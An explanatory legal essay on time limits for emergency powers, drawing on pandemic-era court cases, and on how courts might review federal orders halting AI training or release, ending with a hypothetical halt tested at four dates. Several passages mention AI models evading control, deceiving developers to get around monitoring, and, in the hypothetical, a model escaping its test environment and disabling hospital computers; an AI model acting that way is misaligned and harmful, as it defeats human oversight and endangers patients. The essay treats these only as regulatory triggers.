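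A legislature's vote can resolve the objection that an official lacked authority, but it cannot cure every legal defect. It would not have saved New York's ten-person cap on worship, because the First Amendment binds legislatures too.

### Who renews, and what silence means

The case for time limits is that they force officials to produce evidence and politicians to take responsibility. When a Michigan justice asked in September 2020 when Governor Whitmer's powers would end, her lawyer said it was probably "a matter of months", depending on immunity, vaccines and treatments. Under the 28-day statute, Whitmer would have had to put those benchmarks to the legislature and ask for a specific number of days, and legislators would have had to vote on her request.

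The eviction ban modestly supports the claim about evidence. After the previous order lapsed, the CDC issued a new one in August that covered only areas where the virus was spreading quickly and would stop applying to a county when transmission fell. But Kavanaugh's warning may have caused the narrower scope as much as the expiry did.

Neither benefit is likely if the person who holds the power can also renew it. The standard example is the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A president's emergency declaration under the act ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis, and presidents kept renewing it for more than four decades. The annual deadline prompts very little debate.

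The same act requires each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency, but for decades Congress did not do so. Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's agreement. After *Chadha*, it changed the act, and ending an emergency now requires either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued.

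Michigan's 1976 act is in some ways the reverse of this. The governor needed a majority in both houses to extend an emergency, while a president can extend one unless two thirds of both houses object. Both statutes contain an expiry date, but whether the legislature must approve an extension or must object to stop it is a more important choice for a drafter than whether to include an expiry date.

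The obvious objection to Michigan's arrangement is that a power can lapse while people are still in danger. The original eviction ban lapsed this way, and so did Wisconsin's first emergency in May 2020. Hagedorn treated whether to extend an emergency as the legislature's decision, which is a correct reading of the statute. But a legislature may fail to act without having decided to let the power lapse, because its two houses disagree or its leaders want to avoid a difficult vote.

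When a legislature doesn't vote on an emergency measure, the law must treat its silence as either approval or rejection. If silence counts as approval, an executive can govern by decree for years with the support of one third of one house. If it counts as rejection, a small group that controls the legislature's agenda can end a measure that most members would have kept. Which mistake is worse depends on the power. If a ban on selling paint lapses by accident, it does little harm and officials can restore the ban. But some measures are useless after a gap, such as a quarantine that people have already left.

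### The limits states enacted after 2020

During the pandemic and just after it, state legislatures introduced thousands of bills to limit health officials' powers. Most failed, but at least 25 states enacted such laws, according to ChangeLab Solutions' *Consequences of COVID-Era Judicial Decisions & Public Health–Related Laws* (2024). Time limits were only one kind of restriction in these laws.

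Mello thinks courts may reasonably demand better evidence as an emergency goes on, but she is much more critical of the legislatures. According to a Stanford Health Policy summary of their article, she and her colleagues argue that state reforms worsened the weaknesses COVID-19 had revealed in emergency powers and endangered future responses. These positions are compatible because a judge who asks for evidence leaves a well-supported order in force, while a fixed time limit ends even a well-supported order unless legislators act.

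In November 2020, Kentucky's supreme court unanimously upheld Governor Andy Beshear's use of emergency powers but added that the legislature could narrow them. Michigan's supreme court had struck down the 1945 act 41 days earlier. The two states' statutes and constitutional provisions were nearly identical, according to *One Virus, Two Results*, an article in the Kentucky Law Journal.

In February 2021, Kentucky's legislature overrode Governor Beshear's veto and limited many of his emergency orders to 30 days unless it extended them. He could not renew them himself. A trial judge blocked the new laws in March. Beshear argued that the limit would force him to call the legislature back every month. The legislature sits for at most 60 days in even years and 30 in odd ones, and only the governor can summon it at other times. If an epidemic began in late April, members would not meet again until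 January unless he called them.

The state supreme court lifted the injunction on August 21, 2021. Justice VanMeter (2021), writing for the court in *Cameron v. Beshear*, thought the fear of monthly sessions was exaggerated, since the legislature had already extended some orders for up to 90 days and could agree to longer periods. He quoted Justice Robert Jackson's argument, from a 1952 case about President Truman's seizure of steel mills, that a free country must not leave control of emergency powers to the executive who uses them.

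That let the 30-day limit take effect, but the court did not decide whether it was constitutional. VanMeter wrote that the parties had not argued the point adequately, and he made "no definitive pronouncement" on it. Justice Lisabeth Hughes, joined by the chief justice, called the limit a "kill switch" that left the executive powerless after 30 days, and she knew of nothing like it in Kentucky law. She doubted whether legislators who cannot call themselves into session may pass a law that in practice forces the governor to call them.

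Two weeks later Beshear called a special session. Infections and hospital admissions were rising, and more than 7,400 Kentuckians had died. The legislature extended the state of emergency and more than 60 other orders and administrative actions until January 15, 2022, according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2021). It also directed federal money to testing and antibody treatment. But it overrode another veto to void mask rules for schools and childcare and bar similar statewide mandates until 2023.

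Legislators kept most of the governor's measures and dropped the ones they opposed, and voters could see who had done it. The emergency did not simply lapse, as critics of short limits fear, or get blanket approval, as happens under the National Emergencies Act. Someone who thinks masks in schools saved lives during the Delta wave will count the end of the school mask requirement as a serious loss. The limit moved the decision to the legislature, which may have decided wrongly.

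One special session is weak evidence, and wider comparisons don't add much. *Reclaiming Public Health Authority* (Adler, Parmet, Tvrdy and colleagues, 2024) cites research that associates the political environments behind such limits with higher death rates and more strain on intensive care. Places with those environments differed from others in many ways besides their emergency statutes, so the research is limited evidence about time limits in particular.

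Kentucky's arrangement also worked partly because Beshear was willing to call the session. In November 2022 the state's voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have let legislative leaders call one themselves, so if a future governor's orders run out between sessions, the legislature cannot extend them unless the governor calls it into session.

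## Whether an order halting AI development would meet the same courts

Kentucky and Michigan had to decide who could prolong an emergency order and what would happen if nobody acted. Congress faced the same choices in December 2026, with several bills pending that would let federal officials stop a company from training or releasing an AI model. None had become law, so no court had ruled on such a power. Lawyers had published analyses of a narrower order, issued by the Commerce Department in June 2026, but these dealt mainly with export law. How judges would treat a full halt has to be inferred from other cases, including the pandemic ones.

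### A halt by letter

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the AI developer Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a license. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The license requirement applied "until further notice". It covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from all users.

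Two weeks later Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5. In his letter he cited "significant progress" in talks with the company and a commitment to work on standards, but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). By mid-July he had withdrawn the controls altogether. He cited an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

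The order restricted access to two Anthropic models, which took them off the market worldwide, but it did not stop the company from training new ones. It lacked the usual time limits, since the letter had no end date and the statute behind it, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, has no sunset clause. The statute also exempts the department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, under which companies normally ask judges to review an agency's reasons. A company can still argue that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

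An earlier export statute did have an expiry date. When it lapsed in 2001, President George W. Bush declared an emergency under another law to keep the regulations in force, and presidents renewed that emergency every year until 2018.

Officials also had informal influence over releases. In June an executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess new frontier models (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers. If a company delays a release because officials asked it to, it has no formal order to challenge,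 so judges may never review the arrangement.

### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican sponsor.

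Other proposals are simpler. A July bill would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a bill that would make the ban permanent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause but proposes legislation that would let the government block risky training. It would also require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

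| Proposal | Who would act | What they could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | Block dangerous models, though with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | Refuse the approval a developer needs before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce secretary and a testing center in the department | Block releases, issue emergency halting orders, limit how fast capabilities grow |
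| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Department | Order emergency action, which could include slowing, suspending or shutting down a system |
| Sanders bill | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Enforce a permanent ban on superintelligence |
| Amodei's proposal | Federal government | Block risky training and enforce a fixed wait between model generations |

Published accounts of the three Commerce Department bills are much clearer about who could stop a model than about how long the stop would last. Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act's emergency power is for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "due process". The announcement does not give a maximum length for a halt, name anyone who could renew it or explain how a company could challenge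 it in court. Hashim and colleagues don't mention an expiry date for a blocking order in any of the three bills. Of the proposals in the table, only the permanent ban and Amodei's wait have a stated duration.

The triggers also leave a lot to judgment. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its original July text, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, certain crimes or cyberattacks committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The text defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", but doesn't specify how near in time or how likely an impending risk must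 be.

Its other definitions could weaken an order against training. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 computing operations and that somebody makes available or uses in commerce. A company whose unfinished model is still below that threshold could argue that it doesn't have a frontier model. The government could answer that the definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes risks from development. Wisconsin's health department lost its stay-at-home order over similar questions of statutory wording, so a drafter who wants to cover unfinished training runs should name them in the text.

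### Four premises

To predict that courts would tolerate an AI halt at first and then lose patience, one has to assume four things:

1. A halt burdens a right that courts protect strongly.
2. Officials get latitude early in a crisis because little is known.
3. That latitude shrinks as evidence accumulates.
4. Officials grant exemptions, and challengers can use them as comparators.

Limits on worship fitted the first and fourth fairly well once *Tandon* had set the rules. The second and third were contested even for worship limits, since only Roberts changed sides. An AI halt fits some of the four much worse than others.

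### Speech or commerce

An AI company would want judges to treat a halt as a limit on speech, because if they treat it as ordinary business regulation, the government needs only a conceivable reason for it, as Michigan did when it closed gyms.

The company's closest older case also involved export licenses. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program, and federal rules required him to get a license first. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that source code was protected expression and that the license rules were an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the court could rule, so *Bernstein* is not binding. Model weights, the billions of numbers that training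 produces, also differ from source code in that nobody can read them the way programmers read code to learn how something works.

Developers could also argue that they are expressing themselves when they choose how a model should answer, such as by training it to be polite or to refuse certain requests. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expression. But Justice Barrett wrote in her concurrence that if a company hands such decisions to an AI system, it is less clear that a human being is expressing anything.

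Trial judges have been cautious too. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida allowed a mother's suit against a chatbot company over her son's suicide to proceed. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. That argument might help a developer whose released model already has millions of users.

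The Supreme Court has made it harder for a government to avoid the First Amendment by classifying speech as something else. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), Colorado argued that its ban on conversion therapy for minors regulated treatment, but the Court ruled for a counselor who challenged the ban as it applied to talk therapy. This helps an AI company only where the government objects to the content of a model's output.

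The government's better argument is that a halt targets what a model can do. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York had closed a bookstore for a year under its public health law because customers were using it for prostitution. The owner argued that this violated the First Amendment, and the justices ruled against him because the closure had nothing to do with books. An order to stop training because a model keeps breaking out of its test environment resembles that closure.

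The argument is weaker for one trigger in the FRONTIER Act, which is whether a model gives dangerous help with a biological weapon. That depends on the content of the model's answers, so a company could say that the government is restricting information because of its subject. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a law against helping terrorist groups even though it accepted a similar point, that whether the plaintiffs could give advice depended on what they wanted to say.

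Courts should probably treat training, internal use and release differently. A training run has no audience, and neither does a model that writes code inside the company for its successor, which is the use Amodei's waiting period would restrict. Release reaches users, and publishing the weights for anyone to download is closest to what Bernstein wanted to do. Judging from these cases, a halt on training would most likely get rational basis review, while a ban on release might get intermediate scrutiny.

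*TikTok v. Garland*, decided in January 2025, is a fair guide to that middle test. The Supreme Court considered a law that would ban the video app, which had 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, treated the law as neutral about content, and unanimously upheld it under that test. A developer therefore could not count on winning merely by persuading a judge that speech is involved.

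Treating release as speech would also affect licensing. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, officials who license speech because of its content must decide within a short fixed time, and the applicant must get a prompt court ruling. The Ninth Circuit panel faulted the encryption rules partly because they lacked such safeguards. If judges took the same view of the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, the Act would need decision deadlines from the first day, whether or not courts become less deferential over time.

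### Who may order a halt in the first week

In *Jacobson*, the Supreme Court deferred to a state, but a federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Early uncertainty may persuade a judge to trust the agency's account of the danger, but it doesn't give the agency a power that Congress didn't. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's eviction ban failed in court for this reason.

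In February 2026, the Supreme Court applied the same principle in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. The president had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency statute. Six justices held that the statute authorized no tariffs, so they did not have to decide whether the emergencies were real or how long they had lasted.

The June order against Anthropic raises this kind of question. Export law covers sending things abroad or giving controlled technology to foreigners. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog asks whether a company has "exported" anything when a foreigner types a prompt and receives a reply. Mayer Brown calls the use of export controls on AI models and on access to them unprecedented. Six days after the order, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) called it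 a significant new application of those powers. Anthropic could have raised these objections on the day the letter arrived, because none of them depends on how long the order has been in force.

Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges have decided for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. So an agency that stretches an old law to cover AI would get little deference on its hardest question, whether the law covers AI at all, though it might still get deference on the facts.

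If Congress passed a statute clearly authorizing emergency halts, most of these problems would be fixed. Opponents would then have to challenge a particular order's facts or procedure, or raise a constitutional objection. Courts' deference in the early weeks would matter much more, because the main remaining dispute would be over the government's factual judgment.

The SAFE AI Act's timetable could create a different weakness. Hashim and colleagues report that the emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. In the meantime, the secretary could halt a model as dangerous before the department had written standards for acceptable safety. The company could then argue that Congress had given its power to the secretary without instructions for using it, the objection that defeated Michigan's 1945 act.

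That objection is weaker in federal court. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a broad grant of power to raise money for telephone and internet service, and kept a test that Congress has failed only twice, both times in 1935. A phrase such as "serious and immediate danger" would probably pass. The company would do better to challenge the evidence, because without standards the secretary would have to explain the danger from scratch.

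States could also act. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as a floor that leaves states free to adopt stronger protections, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft in September that would override state AI laws. A governor who ordered a halt under a state emergency statute could rely on *Jacobson* more directly than any federal official could. But the developer could argue that one state was regulating a national market, and might be able to move the training run to another state within days.

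### Evidence that the companies hold

Alito expected officials to learn more each month and so write better rules. That assumes the danger stays roughly the same while they study it. An AI developer may replace its model several times a year, and the new model may be able to do things the old one could not. Tests that showed the old model was safe then become less useful, much as early vaccine data do when a new variant arrives.

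Some knowledge does carry over. Officials who have watched one model escape from a test environment know more about how to build the next environment, and they can reuse their orders and test procedures. Alito's argument rests on three things that can change as an emergency continues. Officials have more time to draft orders, regardless of how capabilities change. Some of their knowledge may become outdated with each new generation of models. The alternatives to a halt depend on whether developers find better safeguards.

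The two-week gap between Lutnick's letters gives Alito some support. On June 12 the government's rule covered every foreigner in the world. By June 26 it had a list of approved users, and Anthropic's own foreign employees were covered too (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). If officials can write a narrower rule in 14 days, a judge may reasonably ask why a later broad order needs to last for months. But Lutnick never explained the danger publicly, so it is hard to tell whether the second rule was better informed or only the result of bargaining.

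In the worship cases, the state and the church could cite the same studies of how the virus spread. A developer challenging a halt to AI development would hold much of the relevant evidence itself, including the test results, the incident records and the model. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would have to justify its order, perhaps with evidence it could get only from the developer. A judge might fairly excuse the government's thin evidence if the developer had refused to share more.

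Under rational basis review, the government could have the advantage. A company challenging an order to halt AI development might lose even with excellent safety data, just as Michigan's gym owners would not necessarily have won with good evidence.

The bills would give people outside AI companies more information about the companies' models. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July FRONTIER Act, calls it "a visibility bill at heart", with transparency rules, independent audits and incident reporting as well as an emergency power. The bill's list of critical safety incidents includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases the risk. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies.

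With that access, a regulator could write a much better order than Lutnick's. But if evaluators have worked inside a company for a year, a judge has good reason to reject a plea that officials lacked time or information. Alito's argument would then apply strongly, though the year should run from the evaluators' arrival rather than from the declaration of an emergency.

Amodei's waiting period would end by itself after 60 to 90 days. That is short, and in *Block* Holmes counted a short duration in the government's favor. But the wait would recur with each much stronger model. If such models arrived every six months, the waits would take up between a third and a half of each year, and a company could call this a permanent limit on its pace of work. The government could answer that each wait concerns a different model with its own risks. The eviction ban's defenders had a weaker answer because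 they kept extending the same measure.

### Exemptions for trusted partners

Officials would almost certainly grant exemptions from a halt. Lutnick did so within two weeks. OpenAI launched its new GPT-5.6 that day too, but only for a few partners that the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A hospital or security firm left off the list would have obvious comparators in the companies on it.

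A company could not win under *Tandon* merely because the order exempted a competitor. *Tandon* interprets the First Amendment's Free Exercise Clause and does not give ordinary businesses a right to be treated as well as every exempt competitor. A religious organization that depended on the banned model might try the argument. Courts would normally apply rational basis review to everyone else's claims, and uneven exemptions rarely matter under that standard.

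A speech claim falls somewhere between the two. In the TikTok case, the company complained that Congress had ignored other Chinese apps that collect data on Americans. The justices replied that the First Amendment does not require the government to address every part of a problem at once. Under *Tandon*, treating even one comparable app better would have triggered strict scrutiny. In a speech case, exemptions are mainly evidence about motive. They can show that officials don't believe their own account of the danger, or that they want to punish a particular speaker.

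The July FRONTIER Act has an exemption of this kind. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. A developer could point out that the same model is no less dangerous when a federal agency runs it. Congress could answer that agencies are supervised in other ways and may need the model for defense. That answer should satisfy rational basis review, and probably intermediate scrutiny.

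Exemptions could matter more under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary if it treats similar cases differently without a reasonable explanation. If Congress passes a halt power and leaves orders under it subject to the act, a developer could challenge an order that stops its model while a rival's equally capable one stays on sale. If Congress excludes those orders from the act, as it did in the export statute, the developer loses this argument. Congress's choice could affect the outcome more than how long the emergency has lasted.

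### Deference on national security

A government defending an AI halt would probably call it a matter of national security, as Lutnick's letter in effect did. Judges give such claims more weight than most, and for longer. The Supreme Court decided *Humanitarian Law Project* 14 years after Congress passed the law being challenged. Roberts, who wrote the majority opinion, applied a demanding test because the law restricted speech, but he accepted the government's prediction that even peaceful advice would help terrorists. He wrote that "the lack of competence on the part of the courts is marked" in collecting evidence and drawing inferences in this field. He gave much the same reason for trusting California's health officials in May 2020, but within months a majority of the Court abandoned that reasoning in cases about limits on worship.

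Secrecy may explain part of the difference. Epidemiologists published their findings, so a church's lawyer could use them to challenge an order. Evidence about spies or weapons often stays classified, so a challenger may know no more in the tenth year than in the first. A case about AI could resemble either kind, because some of the evidence comes from published tests and some from government work that officials would not discuss in open court.

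TikTok's two court cases are an even better comparison, because the government did better in the second. In August 2020 President Trump ordered a ban under the 1977 emergency statute, and the Commerce Department issued the rules. Judge Carl Nichols, of the federal trial court in Washington, blocked them that autumn. He took the security evidence seriously but found that the ban probably exceeded the statute, which protects personal communications and the exchange of information. Another judge blocked a similar ban on WeChat because it raised serious First Amendment questions.

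Congress then held hearings, received classified briefings and passed a specific law in 2024. When the justices upheld it in January 2025, they gave substantial weight to Congress's judgment about the threat. More than four years had passed since the first order, but the government now had a clear statute and a fuller record. If courts' tolerance simply ran out with time, the government's position should have been weaker by then.

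Courts don't accept every security claim. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified a prior restraint. In March 2021 Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the Defense Department from treating the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company, after finding the department's evidence weak. The drone maker DJI lost a similar case in September 2025 because the judge, though he rejected several of the department's reasons, thought the remaining evidence was enough.

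Even a well-founded order can fail in court if the company never learns the reasons for it. *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014) concerned a Chinese-owned firm that President Obama had ordered to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the firm was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, because the order took away its property. The court did not question the president's judgment about the danger. An AI developer could make the same argument about a halt that destroyed the value of a finished model, and Lutnick's June letter would have been easy to challenge on this ground because it gave no basis for the restrictions. The government could fix this by giving its reasons and a prompt chance to reply, and it could keep the halt in place while it did so.

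## One AI halt order tested at four dates

In this hypothetical case, a model in training at one AI company breaks out of its test environment and disables hospital computers in several states. Acting under a federal statute, the secretary of commerce orders every developer in the country to stop any training run above a set size. On day 45, the secretary exempts government contractors. By day 200, engineers have built inspection tools that can check what a training run is producing and stop that run without stopping others, so a full halt may no longer be necessary. The order is still in effect on day 400.

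A rival developer, whose models had nothing to do with the incident, considers suing on days 5, 60, 200 and 400. Each time, a judge would have to answer the same questions:

1. Does the statute authorize the order?
2. Which standard of review applies?
3. What evidence does the secretary need?
4. Whom does the order treat better than the rival?
5. Should the judge block the order while the case runs?

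Some answers depend on how Congress wrote the statute. Draft A lets the secretary suspend training that poses a serious and immediate danger, until the secretary finds that the danger has passed. Draft B has the same trigger, but each order ends after 30 days unless the secretary renews it by publishing findings on why the danger persists and why nothing milder would work. After 180 days the order ends unless Congress votes to continue it, and a sunset clause ends the statute after five years.

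Both drafts expressly cover unfinished training runs and leave orders subject to the Administrative Procedure Act. Their trigger is fairly loose, whereas a bill Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would let a judge block a model only for an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

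### Day 5

The hospitals are still offline, and nobody knows how the model got out. There is clearly an immediate danger at the company responsible. It is less clear that there is one at the rival, and judges may examine that question however new the emergency is. In May 2025 the Energy Department used an emergency power to keep a Michigan coal plant running for 90 days, just before it was due to retire. In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), all three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington who heard the case agreed that the department had exceeded its authority, as Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle (2026) report in *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*. The court found that the department could not use the power without an imminent need, according to Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Loses First Court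 Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants* (2026), a statement by lawyers for some of the challengers.

If training is not speech, courts apply rational basis review to the constitutional claim, and the halt passes easily. The Administrative Procedure Act adds a harder test. A judge may not substitute her own judgment for the secretary's, but the secretary must have considered the relevant facts and obvious alternatives, and must explain how the facts led to the decision.

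An early order can fail this test. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010 and killed eleven people, the Interior Department halted new deepwater drilling for six months. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the halt 25 days later, in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* (2010). The department's report examined one company's accident but did not analyze the danger at the 33 other rigs the halt stopped. The report discussed the risks of drilling in more than 1,000 feet of water, but the halt applied from 500 feet. The judge, Martin Feldman, saw no sign that the department had considered stopping only the rigs that didn't meet new safety rules. Eight experts who had reviewed the report said publicly that they disagreed with a blanket halt.

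Feldman asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" Aviation regulators do ground every plane of a type when they suspect a shared fault, so the comparison is weaker than it sounds. The AI secretary would have to explain why the rival might share the fault, for instance that most large developers use similar test environments. The size limit also has to match the evidence. If the secretary's experts were worried only about runs ten times larger, the order would have the same problem as the 500-foot line.

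At this point the order favors only developers whose runs are below the limit, and a judge would accept that if the limit makes sense.

The judge would probably leave the halt in place. The rival's losses count as irreparable, because a company can't normally recover damages from the federal government for an unlawful order. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida relied on this rule in *State of Florida v. Becerra* (2021), when the state sued over lost cruise ship business. But a mistake on day 5 could disable more hospitals. Most of the idle oil rigs had passed an inspection after the explosion, whereas nobody yet has a comparable way to inspect a training run. Draft B makes it easier for her to wait, since the order has only 25 days left. Kavanaugh voted to leave the eviction ban in place in June 2021 for much the same reason.

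If training counts as speech, intermediate scrutiny would apply, and the secretary would have to show that the halt does not restrict much more than necessary. The secretary could probably show this for a few weeks, while nobody can tell a safe training run from a dangerous one.

### Day 60

Government contractors have been training large models again for 15 days under an exemption. Neither draft mentions exemptions, but a judge would probably read a power to stop all dangerous runs as including a power to stop only some of them. But the exemption weakens the secretary's claim that every run above the limit is an immediate danger.

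Under rational basis review, the rival would lose on this point, as Michigan's gym owners did when they pointed to the open restaurants. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the secretary needs a reason for the exemption. If the reason is that contractors train in buildings with no internet connection, under government supervision, the rival could offer to do the same, and the secretary would have to explain why that isn't enough. If the reason is that the military needs the contractors' models, the rival can't match that, but the secretary should acknowledge accepting some danger in return for another benefit.

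The evidence should also be better than on day 5, since investigators have had two months to find out how the model escaped. Draft A does not require the secretary to publish what they learned. If the exemption notice gives no reasons, the government's lawyers cannot supply them later, because the judge reviews the reasons officials gave when they acted. Under Draft B, the secretary had to publish findings on day 30 and must do so again on day 60. The day 60 findings must explain why the danger requires the rival to stay idle but not the contractors. The rival can read that explanation before deciding whether to sue.

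A judge who finds no good explanation could still leave the halt in force and order the secretary to justify or reconsider the exemption. That seems the most likely result under either draft.

If training counts as speech, the exemption looks more suspicious, but as in the TikTok case, it would not by itself invalidate the halt. Strict scrutiny could apply if the secretary exempted contractors because of the content their models would produce.

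### Day 200

The closest real case is the CDC's halt on cruises, which it ordered on March 14, 2020, and extended three times. On October 30 it replaced the halt with a four-phase reopening plan that required cruise lines to build laboratories on board, run trial voyages and obtain a certificate before carrying passengers. Florida sued, and in June 2021 Judge Steven Merryday ruled for the state because he thought the CDC had probably exceeded its statutory authority. He also addressed two questions about time that would matter for an AI halt.

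An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer the important ones before the rule takes effect. It can skip this for "good cause", such as an emergency. Merryday thought the CDC might have had good cause in March 2020, but that a "no-longer-new" pandemic was not a sufficient excuse in October, 232 days after cruising stopped. The CDC had asked the public for information in July and received about 13,000 responses, then issued its plan without answering any of them.

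Here elapsed time does count against the government, whatever the danger is. An AI halt that applies to every developer would probably be a rule in this sense, so on day 200 it would be vulnerable to challenge under either draft if the secretary had not begun a comment process. Congress could avoid the dispute in Draft B by stating that the published findings replace that process for the first 180 days.

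The other question is whether the new inspection tools make the halt unreasonable. Florida argued that the CDC had ignored vaccines. Merryday replied that a judge reviewing whether an order was reasonable must disregard later changes. Under Draft A, the halt dates from day 0, when no inspection tools existed, so they can't make the original decision unreasonable. The rival would have to ask the secretary to lift the halt, then sue over a refusal or a long delay. Under Draft B, the order in force on day 200 dates from the renewal on day 180, and the secretary must renew it again on day 210. If engineers finished the tools on day 190, the secretary must address them in the next findings, and a judge can test the secretary's reasons as of each renewal date.

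The secretary could reasonably answer that the tools might work in one data center and fail in another, and that a few weeks of trials are needed. But the secretary should then publish what a developer must install to resume. Merryday also faulted the CDC for reopening instructions that were vague and kept changing.

The outcome now depends most on whether training counts as speech. A full halt would still pass rational basis review, which applies if training is not speech. If it is speech, intermediate scrutiny requires the secretary to explain why inspection would not protect people nearly as well, which is difficult now that the inspection tools exist.

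Draft B gives the government a stronger statutory argument than Draft A does. Congress voted on day 180 to continue this halt, so the rival can hardly argue that Congress never meant to allow it. Without that vote, the order would have ended and the rival would have no need to sue.

Under Draft A, a judge could well block the halt for developers who install the tools. Merryday ignored the vaccines when he asked whether the CDC's plan was reasonable, but he relied on them when he weighed the harm of blocking it. A judge could use inspection tools the same way if the rival will probably win on some other ground, such as the missing comment process. Under Draft B, the judge is more likely to wait ten days for the next findings.

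### Day 400

Florida sued 390 days after the first cruise order and won on day 461. It said it had waited because it relied on the CDC's assurances that ships would sail soon, and Judge Merryday accepted this explanation. AI developers might also hesitate to sue a regulator whose approval they need, so a first challenge as late as day 400 is plausible.

Under Draft A, nobody has had to decide anything about the halt since day 0, apart from the exemption. The statute still requires an immediate danger, but the secretary's evidence is more than a year old and concerns a model that developers may have long since surpassed. Merryday complained that the CDC was still using stale data from its first orders. The secretary might be able to show that newer models are even more dangerous, but Draft A doesn't require anyone to collect that evidence before someone sues. The rival could also cite *Chastleton*,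 the Washington rent case, to argue that the facts behind the halt no longer exist.

It could add that Congress had handed over too much power. Merryday thought a statute should make clear how long an agency can restrict an industry without Congress's approval. Draft B meets that standard, but Draft A does not. However, he wrote in 2021, when he expected the Supreme Court to tighten its limits on how much power Congress can hand over, and in 2025 the Court kept its lenient test. The objection would probably fail even against Draft A.

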